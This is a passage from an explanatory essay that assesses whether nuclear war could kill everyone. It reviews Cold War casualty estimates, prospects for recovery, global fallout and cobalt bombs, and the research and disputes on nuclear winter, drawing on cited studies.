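As the Soviet arsenal grew, so did the expected number of American deaths. Burr cites a 1967 government report that estimated the toll from a Soviet first strike at 48 million in 1964 and 91 million in 1968. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), considered an attack on 250 American cities with 7,800 megatons. Atomic Archive's *The OTA Study* gives the range of expected deaths as 100 to 165 million. The upper figure comes from a Defense Department study that assumed only ground bursts and no civil defence.

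In Operation Square Leg, a 1980 exercise, British officials assumed that 205 Mt would fall on the United Kingdom and kill 29 million of its 56 million people. Soviet documents are much scarcer, but Andrian Danilevich, a general on the Soviet General Staff, told American interviewers after the Cold War that a 1972 study had predicted 80 million Soviet deaths from an American first strike. American officials had calculated a similar toll in 1967, 77 to 81 million, for a retaliatory attack on Soviet cities.

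The highest well-known estimate came from an international committee of doctors and scientists, which produced it for the World Health Organization in 1983. According to Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983), the committee concluded that a full-scale war would kill 1.1 billion people outright and leave another 1.1 billion injured or sick from radiation, with no medical help. Most of the victims would be in the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe, China and Japan.

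The shares below use the world's population in the year of the imagined war or, for the last two rows, of the study.

| Estimate | Whose deaths it counts | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1958 | United States and communist bloc | 246 million | 8% |
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1959 | United States and Soviet Union | 156 million | 5% |
| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1961 | United States, Soviet Union and China | 191–214 million | 6–7% |
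| First integrated war plan, 1961 | Soviet Union and China | 212 million | 7% |
| Ellsberg's recollection of 1961 | Europe and Asia | 600 million | 20% |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | United States | 100–165 million | 2–4% |
| World Health Organization committee, 1983 | World | 1.1 billion | 23% |

Much of the variation comes from whose deaths each study counted. Most of the American estimates left out deaths in western Europe, Japan and every neutral country. But even if all the injured in the 1983 estimate had died, about 2.5 billion people would have survived, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. Of the three tests, blast and local fallout therefore meet the one for lethality but not the one for reach.

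### What the totals left out

Fire is the best-documented omission from these estimates. After a nuclear explosion, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which people die of heat, smoke or lack of oxygen, even in shelters. The World Health Organization estimates that a 1 Mt bomb would be lethal over about 350 square kilometres with a firestorm, compared with 100 from blast alone, and concludes that fire could kill three to four times as many people as blast.

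American planners knew about fire but usually left it out of their estimates of deaths. Ellsberg, citing research by the political scientist Lynn Eden, reports that they considered it too hard to predict. According to Burr, officials preparing for arms control talks in 1969 admitted that their estimates were too low because they had counted only deaths from blast. The 1958 report, a rare exception, included mass fires that would burn 5.7 percent of American land.

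Counting fire would have raised the national totals by less than a factor of three. The Princeton study of a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces estimated 7 million deaths from blast and heat with the blast model and up to 15 million with the fire model, about double. In a heavily bombed city the increase would have been smaller, because blast would already have killed most of the people.

Ellsberg's claim that fire would have raised the death toll from 600 million to a billion or more is doubtful. The 600 million already included almost everyone in eastern Europe, and fires in the Soviet Union would not have killed people in Finland or India, so nearly all of the extra 400 million deaths would have had to be in the Soviet Union and China. For that to happen, more than 80 percent of the people in those two countries would have had to die, although most Chinese people lived in villages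 far from any target.

A larger gap in the estimates is that they mostly omit deaths from hunger and disease. Most cover deaths only up to some point between the first day and the end of the first year. The 1958 report was unusual in counting some Americans who would die of exposure and starvation after losing their homes and food supplies. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) warned that starvation, exposure and disease could kill as many people as the weapons did directly.

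None of the estimates from around 1960 allowed for smoke that could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, in the abstract for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), suggests that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, and that failed harvests and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions. In the 1959 report, by contrast, fallout accounted for more than half of the expected deaths.

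### Could the survivors rebuild?

Governments also wanted to know whether a country could recover. The best-known optimist about recovery was Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he used a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" to show that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others. He also described a hypothetical doomsday machine that would kill everyone.

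| American deaths | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so around 20 million would survive in the last row's scenario. The recovery times were rough judgments. Kahn divided the country into the largest metropolitan areas and everything else. He thought the towns and farms outside the big cities had enough industry and skilled people to rebuild the cities within a decade or so. He also pointed to the Soviet Union's rapid recovery from the Second World War.

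Other researchers studied particular obstacles to recovery. In *Economic Viability after Thermonuclear War* (1963), the RAND economist Sidney Winter treated recovery as a race to restart production before survivors ran out of stored food, fuel and spare parts. Ira Lowry, also at RAND, studied the size and make-up of the surviving population. Population size alone could recover fairly quickly. If 129 million Americans survived, as in the 1958 report, growth of 1.5 percent a year would restore the original 179 million in about 22 years. Starting from Kahn's 20 million survivors, it would take about 150 years.

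In *Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack* (1976), Carsten Haaland, Conrad Chester and Eugene Wigner of Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that the country would have enough grain to feed the survivors of a 6,559 Mt attack that destroyed about 80 percent of oil refining capacity. Moving the grain would take less than 2 percent of normal rail capacity, but shipments would have to start within two or three weeks. They assumed that people had left the cities before the attack, had good fallout shelters and still had a strong federal government.

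Critics thought such assumptions hid how hard it would be to recover. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a country after a nuclear war would be much weaker than a count of its surviving people and equipment would suggest. A factory is useless if the only plant that makes one of its parts is gone, or if nobody left knows how to run it. Arthur Katz similarly argued in *Life After Nuclear War* (1982) that an attack on a few critical industries could cripple the rest. The Soviet recovery after the Second World War is also a weak precedent, because the Soviet Union kept its government and much of its industry through the war and received American aid.

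The critics have the better argument about industrial recovery, especially after an attack as large as the one in the Oak Ridge study. A failure to recover would be a collapse, but the species would die out only if the survivors also failed at farming, fishing and herding everywhere in the world, including in countries that no one had attacked.

### Did institutional interests colour the numbers?

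In the mid-1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave the Senate surprisingly low estimates of the casualties from a limited nuclear war. The low figures suited the Defense Department, which wanted options for limited nuclear strikes. Physics Today reported in 1979 that the department revised its figures after the Office of Technology Assessment found some of the assumptions unreasonable. According to Daugherty and colleagues, the new range was 3 to 16 million deaths.

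High estimates sometimes served military interests, though. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee consisted mainly of top military and CIA officials. In its 1957 report, the subcommittee used an estimate of up to 85 million American deaths to argue for missile defences, fallout shelters and forces on constant alert. But in 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used an estimate of 50 million American deaths to reject the Air Force's request for the ability to win by striking first.

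Planners could also have had an innocent reason for leaving out fire. Their main job was to make sure that particular targets were destroyed, and blast is easier to predict than fire. The choice was still convenient for the Air Force, because a planner who ignores fire needs more bombs to be confident of destroying a target.

Advocates of civil defence had their own reasons for optimism. Wigner, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had campaigned for shelters for years, and a finding that nobody could recover would have made shelters seem pointless. The Oak Ridge study assumed prior evacuation and good shelters for everyone, which was the policy he wanted.

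The doctors and scientists at the World Health Organization openly wanted to prevent nuclear war. Their 1987 report contains at least one serious exaggeration, the claim that the world's arsenals had 25 to 50 times the explosive power they had in the 1960s. The American arsenal's total yield had peaked around 1960. Their casualty models were more careful, and the fire model corrected an omission. In 2025, more than 30 years after its last report on the subject, the organisation received a mandate to update its work, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gets Mandate to Update Its Work on Health Impacts*.

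## Could fallout or a cobalt bomb have killed everyone?

Local fallout could not have reached people on other continents. But about half the radioactive debris from a ground burst, and nearly all of it from an explosion high in the air, stays aloft and spreads around the world, reaching everyone. Global fallout from ordinary nuclear weapons would have caused millions of cancers, but the doses would have been far too small to threaten the species. A weapon made to spread longer-lived radioactivity might have come much closer to killing everyone, though there is no public evidence that any country built one.

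### How debris travels around the world

A nuclear fireball vaporises the bomb and anything it touches, then rises and carries the radioactive remains with it. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), the cloud from an explosion of less than about 30 kilotons stays in the lower atmosphere. A larger explosion pushes part of the cloud into the stratosphere, which begins about 11 kilometres up. Above 2 to 5 megatons, nearly all of the cloud reaches the stratosphere.

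Rain soon washes debris out of the lower atmosphere, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, so fine particles can circle the globe for months or years. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, reconstructed the path of debris from nuclear weapons tests. On average, the debris that spread worldwide stayed up for 1.1 to 1.3 years. Most of it came down in the middle latitudes, where stratospheric air mixes most easily into the air below. Equatorial and polar regions received about half as much per square kilometre. During the main years of testing, the northern hemisphere received about five times as much as the southern.

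The delay matters because fresh fallout decays quickly. By the rule of thumb for local fallout, year-old debris gives off about a fifty-thousandth as much radiation as it did one hour after the explosion. About five-sixths of the dose it could deliver after that first hour comes within the first year. The true share is higher, since the rule overstates the radiation from old debris.

The tests show the same effect in individual substances. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, the time in which half of it decays, while strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years. Less than 5 percent of the iodine-131 that reached the ground had come through the stratosphere, compared with about 90 percent of the strontium-90. Global fallout therefore consists mostly of a few long-lived substances that deliver their dose slowly.

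### What the weapons tests did to people

Between 1945 and 1980, governments carried out 543 atmospheric nuclear tests with a total yield of 440 Mt. About 189 Mt of this came from fission, which produces most of the dangerous debris. The largest test, a Soviet bomb of 50 Mt, produced little fallout for its size because only 3 percent of its energy came from fission.

Radiation doses to people are usually given in sieverts, and for the penetrating gamma rays from fallout, one sievert corresponds to one gray. UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's yearly dose from the tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) in 1963. The total over all years, past and future, is 3.5 millisieverts, about as much as people receive from natural sources in a year and a half.

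Researchers estimated thyroid doses for 3,545 people who had lived near the Nevada test site. The average was about 0.1 grays, but five people received more than 3 grays, and all five had drunk milk from a family goat. Goats and cows graze over a wide area and concentrate iodine-131 in their milk.

The Disarmament Agency estimated that each megaton would cause 75 to 300 cancers per billion people. For 440 Mt and the 4 billion people alive in the mid-1970s, that gives roughly 130,000 to 530,000 cancers. Nobody can identify these patients among the many people who get cancer for other reasons.

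The tests also produced carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated in 1958 that the carbon-14 from 50 Mt of tests would eventually do serious harm to about 330,000 people. But this harm would be spread over thousands of years, starting at about 40 people a year in a world of 30 billion.

### Scaling up to a nuclear war

A 10,000 Mt war would have about 23 times the total yield of the tests. Multiplying the test dose by 23 gives an average of 80 millisieverts per person. If half the yield came from fission and every weapon exploded high enough to send all its debris around the world, the average would be about 110 millisieverts.

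| Case | Total yield | Average dose over all years |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests | 440 Mt | 3.5 millisieverts |
| Large nuclear war | 10,000 Mt | 80–110 millisieverts |
| Dose at the low end of those that might kill half of people | About 310,000 Mt | 2,500 millisieverts |

The yield in the last row is more than 100 times the crude estimate for the combined yield of all usable warheads in the world today. Even that much would probably not kill half of humanity through global fallout, because people survive a radiation dose spread over decades much better than the same dose received in a day.

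Cancer would be the main result. A common rule of thumb is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If all 8 billion people now alive received the full dose from a 10,000 Mt war, about 30 to 45 million would die of the resulting cancers. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would kill less than 1 percent of people.

Scaling from the tests has serious limits. More than 90 percent of the fission yield came from tests above 1 Mt, which sent much of their debris high into the stratosphere. Most warheads today have smaller yields, so more of their debris would stay in the lower atmosphere and come down within weeks, while it was still highly radioactive. A war could also damage nuclear reactors, and survivors might have to eat contaminated food. According to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, nobody can yet fully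 assess the effects of a nuclear war.

These uncertainties could greatly change the number of cancers but are unlikely to change the answer about extinction. Even if the average dose were ten times higher, it would be about 1 gray, which is below the lowest lethal dose that researchers have used, and it would be spread over a long time. Most people in the tropics and the southern hemisphere would receive less.

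### From Project Gabriel to the 1975 Academy study

Before the tests provided measurements, scientists had to guess. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, made one estimate in 1945, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb. Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take* reports that scientists there thought 10 to 100 hydrogen bombs of a type they were considering might put the human race in peril.

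The US Atomic Energy Commission then began a secret study called Project Gabriel. According to the commission's *Report on Project Gabriel* (1954), Nicholas Smith of Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded in 1949 that strontium-90 was by far the most hazardous product of nuclear explosions over the long term. The body treats strontium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where its radiation can cause cancer. Children are most at risk because their bones are still growing.

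A follow-up study, RAND's *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953), estimated that it would take a war of more than 25,000 Mt to bring everyone in the world up to the maximum permissible amount of strontium-90. That limit was set for the safety of industrial workers, so it was meant to be harmless. RAND declined to estimate a lethal amount because nobody knew what it was.

The figure was also uncertain. RAND expected fallout to land in "blobs" and warned that whole populations might need a stricter limit than workers. Willard Libby, the chemist who led the initial work, later lowered the number of megatons. Still, strontium-90 could have endangered the species only if people had absorbed far more than the workplace limit, and even then it would have killed mostly through cancers that take years to develop.

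The most thorough official study, *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, came from the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council in 1975. It considered a 10,000 Mt war and concentrated on countries far from the explosions. In its summary of the findings, the Disarmament Agency estimated 1.5 to 30 million cases of cancer and genetic damage over 30 years in a population of 5 billion, or at most 0.6 percent of people. The agency was more worried about damage to the ozone layer, and it dismissed as "far-fetched" the idea that fallout would eliminate all life on the planet.

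The Office of Technology Assessment described the same study more cautiously. It stressed that a large war might do irreversible damage to the environment, and that nobody understood the processes well enough to estimate how likely this was. The two accounts are compatible because scientists could estimate radiation doses fairly well by 1975 but knew much less about how ecosystems and farming would respond to a war's other effects.

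### Szilard's calculation

On 12 February 1950, soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Albert Einstein warned that it could become technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and end all life on Earth. Two weeks later, four scientists discussed the new weapon on American radio, in a programme published as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950).

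Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, suggested that enough hydrogen bombs might make life impossible by filling the air with carbon-14. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the US government to start its atomic programme, replied that this would take a very large number of ordinary bombs. Szilard worried about deliberately altered bombs. Their neutrons could turn another element into a radioactive form that lasted about five years, long enough to settle as dust over the whole Earth. He calculated that 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everybody.

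Harrison Brown, a chemist, asked whether any country would kill everyone to avoid defeat. Szilard didn't know, but thought that a country might threaten to. He argued that if Russia was losing a long war and threatened to set off its bombs unless its enemies stopped, nobody would dare to assume it was bluffing, so Russia would be invincible. Szilard also agreed with Brown that it would be easier to kill all people than only some, because nobody could rely on the wind to carry the dust to one country and not another.

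Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many scientists feared such talk would cause public hysteria. But James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, took the calculation seriously enough to check it. According to the newspaper story *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, Arnold thought cobalt was the only practical element for such a bomb. Its radioactive form, cobalt-60, has a half-life of 5.27 years.

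Arnold estimated that the weapon would take five or ten years to make and cost at least $4 to $40 billion. The entire Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion. Despite the story's headline, Arnold doubted that the bomb could kill everyone.

### On the Beach and the doomsday machine

Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) made the idea of extinction by cobalt bomb famous. In the novel, a war with cobalt bombs has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the people of Melbourne wait to die as the radiation drifts south. Debris can cross the equator, as it does in the novel, but nuclear tests show that much less of it reaches the south, and Shute's characters make no serious attempt to shelter.

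Herman Kahn used the idea to think about deterrence. He imagined a doomsday machine that would automatically kill everyone on Earth if, say, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. It would seem to be an ideal deterrent. The threat is as frightening as possible, and it is believable because no one has to decide to carry it out.

Kahn nevertheless thought nobody should build one, mainly because nobody could control it. A computer fault or an enemy's misjudgement would kill everyone, with no chance to limit the disaster. He also expected the example to trouble people comfortable with ordinary nuclear deterrence, since that too relies on threatening far more deaths than anyone would want to cause.

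A doomsday machine also deters only people who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds one but hasn't yet announced it when an American general orders an attack.

### Could a cobalt bomb have killed everyone?

Fallout from a cobalt bomb would keep much more of its radioactivity as it spread around the world than fallout from ordinary weapons. Debris that took a little over a year to come down would lose only about 15 percent of its cobalt-60 to decay. But it would still land unevenly. If some inhabited places received a tenth of the average, the bomb would need ten times as much cobalt to be as deadly there as it would have been if the fallout had landed evenly.

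Whether the fallout killed the people it reached would depend on the dose and their shelter. Suppose a person who stayed outdoors in some place would receive 10 grays from the fallout in the first year, which would probably be fatal. The table shows how the danger would decline if the cobalt-60 stayed where it landed.

| Years after the fallout lands | Share of cobalt-60 left | Outdoor dose per year |
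|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 10 grays |
| 5.3 | 1/2 | 5 grays |
| 10.5 | 1/4 | 2.5 grays |
| 26 | 1/32 | 0.3 grays |
| 53 | About 1/1,000 | 0.01 grays |

After 53 years, living outdoors would add about four times the natural background dose. A shelter with a protection factor of 1,000 would reduce the dose to that level from the first day. Its walls would have to be thicker than for ordinary fallout, because gamma rays from cobalt-60 penetrate further.

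A cobalt bomb differs from ordinary nuclear weapons most in how long its fallout lasts. People can wait out local fallout from ordinary weapons with a few weeks of supplies, but nobody has stored enough food to last 53 years, so survivors of a cobalt bomb would have to go outside to grow food.

At 10 grays a year, they probably could. An hour outdoors every day would add about 0.4 grays in the first year, and less each year after that. This would considerably raise their risk of cancer, but most people would live long enough to have children. They could also scrape contaminated soil off a small field and work there for longer. Rain would wash some of the cobalt away or carry it deeper into the ground, where the soil above would block part of the radiation.

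At 100 grays a year, the same hour outside each day would add about 4 grays in the first year, and farming outdoors would soon become deadly. Enough cobalt would probably leave no viable group anywhere, but it would have to kill people even in good shelters in the places where the least fallout landed. Szilard's figure shows that killing everyone this way was conceivable, but not that 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would have been enough. Arnold's doubts about killing the last survivors were reasonable.

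### Did anyone build a doomsday weapon?

In 1957, Britain tested a bomb at Maralinga, Australia, containing a small amount of cobalt that scientists were trying to use to measure the explosion. This led to rumours of a cobalt bomb. A cobalt bomb that killed its owner's population would have little military use, and the superpowers could already deter each other with ordinary hydrogen bombs.

In 1954 Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10,000 Mt bomb called Sundial. Its yield would have matched that of the entire war in the 1975 Academy study, but it would have destroyed buildings only about seven times as far away as the B-41 would. Nobody built it, and most of the details are still secret.

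The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, that people often describe as a doomsday machine. It entered service in 1985 so that the country could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Soviet leaders could activate it during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed.

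Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter relies on ordinary nuclear missiles and apparently keeps people involved in the decision to launch. It could make a war more likely to escalate to a full-scale exchange, but it would not make the warheads deadlier.

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, is the modern weapon people most often compare to a cobalt bomb. In 2015, Russian television showed, apparently by accident, a document that described using it to contaminate an enemy's coast so badly that people could not use the area for a long time. President Vladimir Putin announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon in a test and that the torpedo's nuclear power unit had run for the first time. Days later, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon.

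Some reports have claimed that Poseidon carries a cobalt warhead, but no public evidence supports this. Estimates of its yield range from about 2 Mt to 100 Mt. An ordinary 100 Mt warhead could devastate a stretch of coast, but its yield would be only 1 percent of that in the Academy study, so it would add little to the radiation dose of people on other continents.

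## Would smoke from burning cities have darkened and cooled the Earth?

Smoke from a nuclear war could do more harm than global fallout. If burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, causing what researchers call nuclear winter. In the most severe modern simulations, a full-scale nuclear war cools the planet by about 9 °C. But nobody knows how much soot would get that high, and estimates based on plausible assumptions range from a few million to 150 million tons.

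### From a burning city to a colder planet

The amount of smoke would depend first on the targets. Strikes on missile silos in farmland would burn much less fuel than strikes on cities. But many ports, refineries, factories and command posts are in or near cities, so a war could burn cities even if neither side set out to kill civilians.

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away. The blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines, but it can also put out flames or bury fuel under rubble. If the remaining fires merge into a firestorm, nearly everything inside it burns. Otherwise they may spread as a conflagration, a large fire with a moving front.

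*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the conditions for a firestorm, based on the mass fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings on fire at once. The wind must be below about 13 kilometres per hour, and there must be at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Hamburg, where a bombing raid led to a firestorm in 1943, had an estimated 120 to 470 kilograms of wood per square metre.

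Soot is the black carbon that forms when fuel burns without enough oxygen. Its effect on the climate depends above all on how high it rises. Like fallout, it soon washes out of the troposphere, the layer of air that contains the weather, but it can stay in the stratosphere above for years. The troposphere is about 7 to 8 kilometres deep at the poles and 16 to 18 at the equator, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

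Soot that stops in the upper troposphere can still reach the stratosphere. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the air around them, and that air rises and carries them up. Researchers call this self-lofting. It happens only if the soot rises above the weather before rain washes it out.

Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Land cools within days and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates from the cooler surface, so less rain falls. The hot soot also speeds up the destruction of ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

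### How 150 million tons becomes five

Researchers measure soot in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million metric tons. The amount that reaches the stratosphere is a product of five factors:

soot = burned area × fuel load × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share reaching the stratosphere

The first row of the table uses round numbers chosen to give 150 Tg, the standard figure for a full-scale exchange. Its burned area is about the size of the United Kingdom. Each later row halves one more factor.

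| Factor | High value | Low value | Soot in the stratosphere after this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned area | 250,000 km² | 125,000 km² | 75 Tg |
| Fuel load | 50 kg per m² | 25 kg per m² | 38 Tg |
| Share of fuel burned | 75% | 37.5% | 19 Tg |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 20 g | 10 g | 9 Tg |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 80% | 40% | 5 Tg |

No single change is extreme, but together they reduce the soot by a factor of 32. The share of soot that reaches the stratosphere could lower the total nearly as much by itself. If that share were only 5 percent and everything else stayed at its high value, the total would be about 9 Tg.

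The factors also affect each other. A district with 25 kilograms of fuel per square metre is below the threshold for a firestorm, so less of its fuel would probably burn and less of its smoke would rise high. Errors in the estimates may therefore compound instead of cancelling out.

### The warning of 1983 and the retreat from it

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that forest fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky for weeks. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that burning cities would be worse, because they contain more fuel and their smoke could reach the stratosphere. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C.

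Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds to spread the smoke and no oceans to release stored heat. Three-dimensional models soon followed. In 1983 the Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov found that the continents would cool severely even with the oceans' warmth. But in 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider concluded that the result would be more like autumn than winter. According to Truthdig's *Nuclear War Would Set Off Climate Catastrophe*, the scientists who had issued the 1983 warning later redid their calculations and lowered their estimate of the threat.

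In their 1990 reassessment, Turco and colleagues considered a range of 20 to 290 Tg of soot from a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet alliance. After seven years of work, researchers were still uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

The milder estimates did not last once models covered more of the upper atmosphere. In simulations from the 2000s, soot warmed by sunlight rose much higher than 1980s models had allowed, so it stayed up for years. The initial cold was less extreme than in the 1983 study but lasted much longer.

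These models also led researchers to worry about smaller wars. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Together, the bombs had less than 0.03 percent of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals but still caused years of significant cooling in the model.

### The 150-teragram simulations

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed simulations of a full-scale nuclear exchange. In its scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each are used against urban areas, for a total yield of 440 megatons. All atmospheric nuclear tests combined had the same yield, but they caused no nuclear winter because they did not burn cities.

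An earlier estimate for this scenario was 180 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere. Coupe and colleagues rounded it down to 150 Tg to allow for more rain. In their climate model, they spread the soot over the United States and Russia during one week in May, at heights of roughly 9 to 13 kilometres. They compared the result with a 2007 simulation that used the same amount of soot but a different climate model.

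In the newer model, soot covers most of the northern hemisphere after a week and begins to drift into the southern hemisphere after two weeks. Some of it eventually rises to about 80 kilometres. In both models, only 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight reaches the ground during the first six months.

After a war, the average global temperature would fall by up to about 9 °C. The coldest point of the last ice age was about 6 °C colder than before industrialisation, but that cooling took thousands of years. North America and Eurasia would be at least 20 °C colder than normal for up to three summers. In Iowa, the nightly minimum would rise above freezing only once in two years. Global rainfall would drop by about half, and the summer monsoon in Asia would fail for at least seven years. These conditions would ruin harvests far from any target.

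| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Time for soot to fall to 37% of its starting amount | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Soot left after ten years | Less than 2 Tg | 19 Tg |
| Largest drop in global rainfall | 58% | 47% |
| Global cooling after about six years | 6 °C | 6 °C |

In the newer model, soot particles stick together and grow, so they fall sooner. Sunlight returns to normal after about ten years, though the world stays 0.5 to 1 °C colder for up to 15 years because the oceans have lost so much heat.

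The close match between the models is good evidence about what 150 Tg of soot would do, but it doesn't show that a war would produce that much, because the researchers put that amount into both models. Coupe and colleagues call the scenario "a near worst case".

Smaller amounts of soot might have mild effects. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, put 12 to 24 Tg into a third climate model. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and disappeared within a year. With 12 Tg, the average global temperature rose by about 0.4 °C in the first summer, because the hot soot radiated heat down to the surface. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, cooling averaged about 0.2 °C with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C with 24 Tg.

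Doubling the soot more than tripled the later cooling, because a larger cloud lofted itself more effectively. However, the model may underestimate lofting. It represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable with more than about 40 Tg of soot.

### The Los Alamos objection

The main challenge to nuclear winter research comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the fireball, fire and smoke instead of assuming how high soot would rise. They used the same scenario of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, with India and Pakistan each exploding 50.

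In 2014, Michael Mills and colleagues had simulated this war with 5 Tg of soot placed 9 to 13.5 kilometres up. In their simulation, average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years, and populated areas lost 20 to 50 percent of the ozone above them. The fires in the Los Alamos simulation produced almost as much soot, about 3.7 Tg, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres. Rain soon removed most of it, and the effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years.

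Both groups used the same basic climate model. When the Los Alamos team put 5 Tg of soot at the heights Mills had assumed, they found cooling similar to his. The groups therefore disagree mostly about fires and smoke plumes.

As Hess explains, Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and two colleagues published a critique objecting that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb of Atlanta with about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre. That is less than a quarter of the minimum for a firestorm and less than a tenth of the fuel load in any of the Indian and Pakistani urban areas in the original scenario. The simulated air was also dry, whereas in moist air condensing water releases heat that helps smoke rise. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

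Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, because concrete buildings burn poorly and collapse into rubble that smothers fires. They defended how short the simulation was by arguing that most of the soot that could rise high would do so early.

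They also ran new simulations with more fuel. Raising the fuel load to the firestorm threshold of 40 kilograms per square metre about doubled the soot in the air. Raising it to 720 kilograms increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They noted that the simulations assumed all the burned fuel became soot, which probably overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

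That generous assumption addresses the objection about the amount of soot. It doesn't address the objection about how high the soot rises, because a plume that stays too low in a dry simulation might rise much higher in moist air. The team agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, did include moisture. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, they simulated individual smoke plumes and put the resulting soot into a climate model. ZME Science reports that in their simulations the same India–Pakistan war cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, but had little or no effect if only suburbs did. This suggests that each group may be roughly right about the kind of fire it modelled.

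The Los Alamos results are weaker evidence against nuclear winter after a full-scale exchange, because warheads of 100 kilotons or more would start larger fires than Hiroshima-sized bombs, and smoke from larger fires tends to rise higher. But Hess reports that Jon Reisner's later simulations did not produce a firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago even with a 100-kiloton explosion. If that is correct for most modern cities, the figure of 150 Tg is much too high.

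### Evidence from real fires

In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, providing an early test of whether black smoke would lift itself into the stratosphere. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke blocked most of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere, soon disappeared, and had no significant effect on the global climate.

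Sagan's prediction was wrong, and its failure showed that a great deal of black smoke is not enough to cause global cooling. But the oil well fires were a poor model of a burning city because they were scattered over large fields and could not form a single column of hot air like the one above a firestorm.

In August 2017, by contrast, forest fires in western Canada sent a few tenths of a teragram of smoke to a height of about 12 kilometres, according to Coupe and colleagues. Only a few percent of the smoke was black carbon, but sunlight warmed the smoky air by about 7 °C and lifted it above 20 kilometres within weeks. CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, notes that scientists in the 1980s had predicted this kind of rise.

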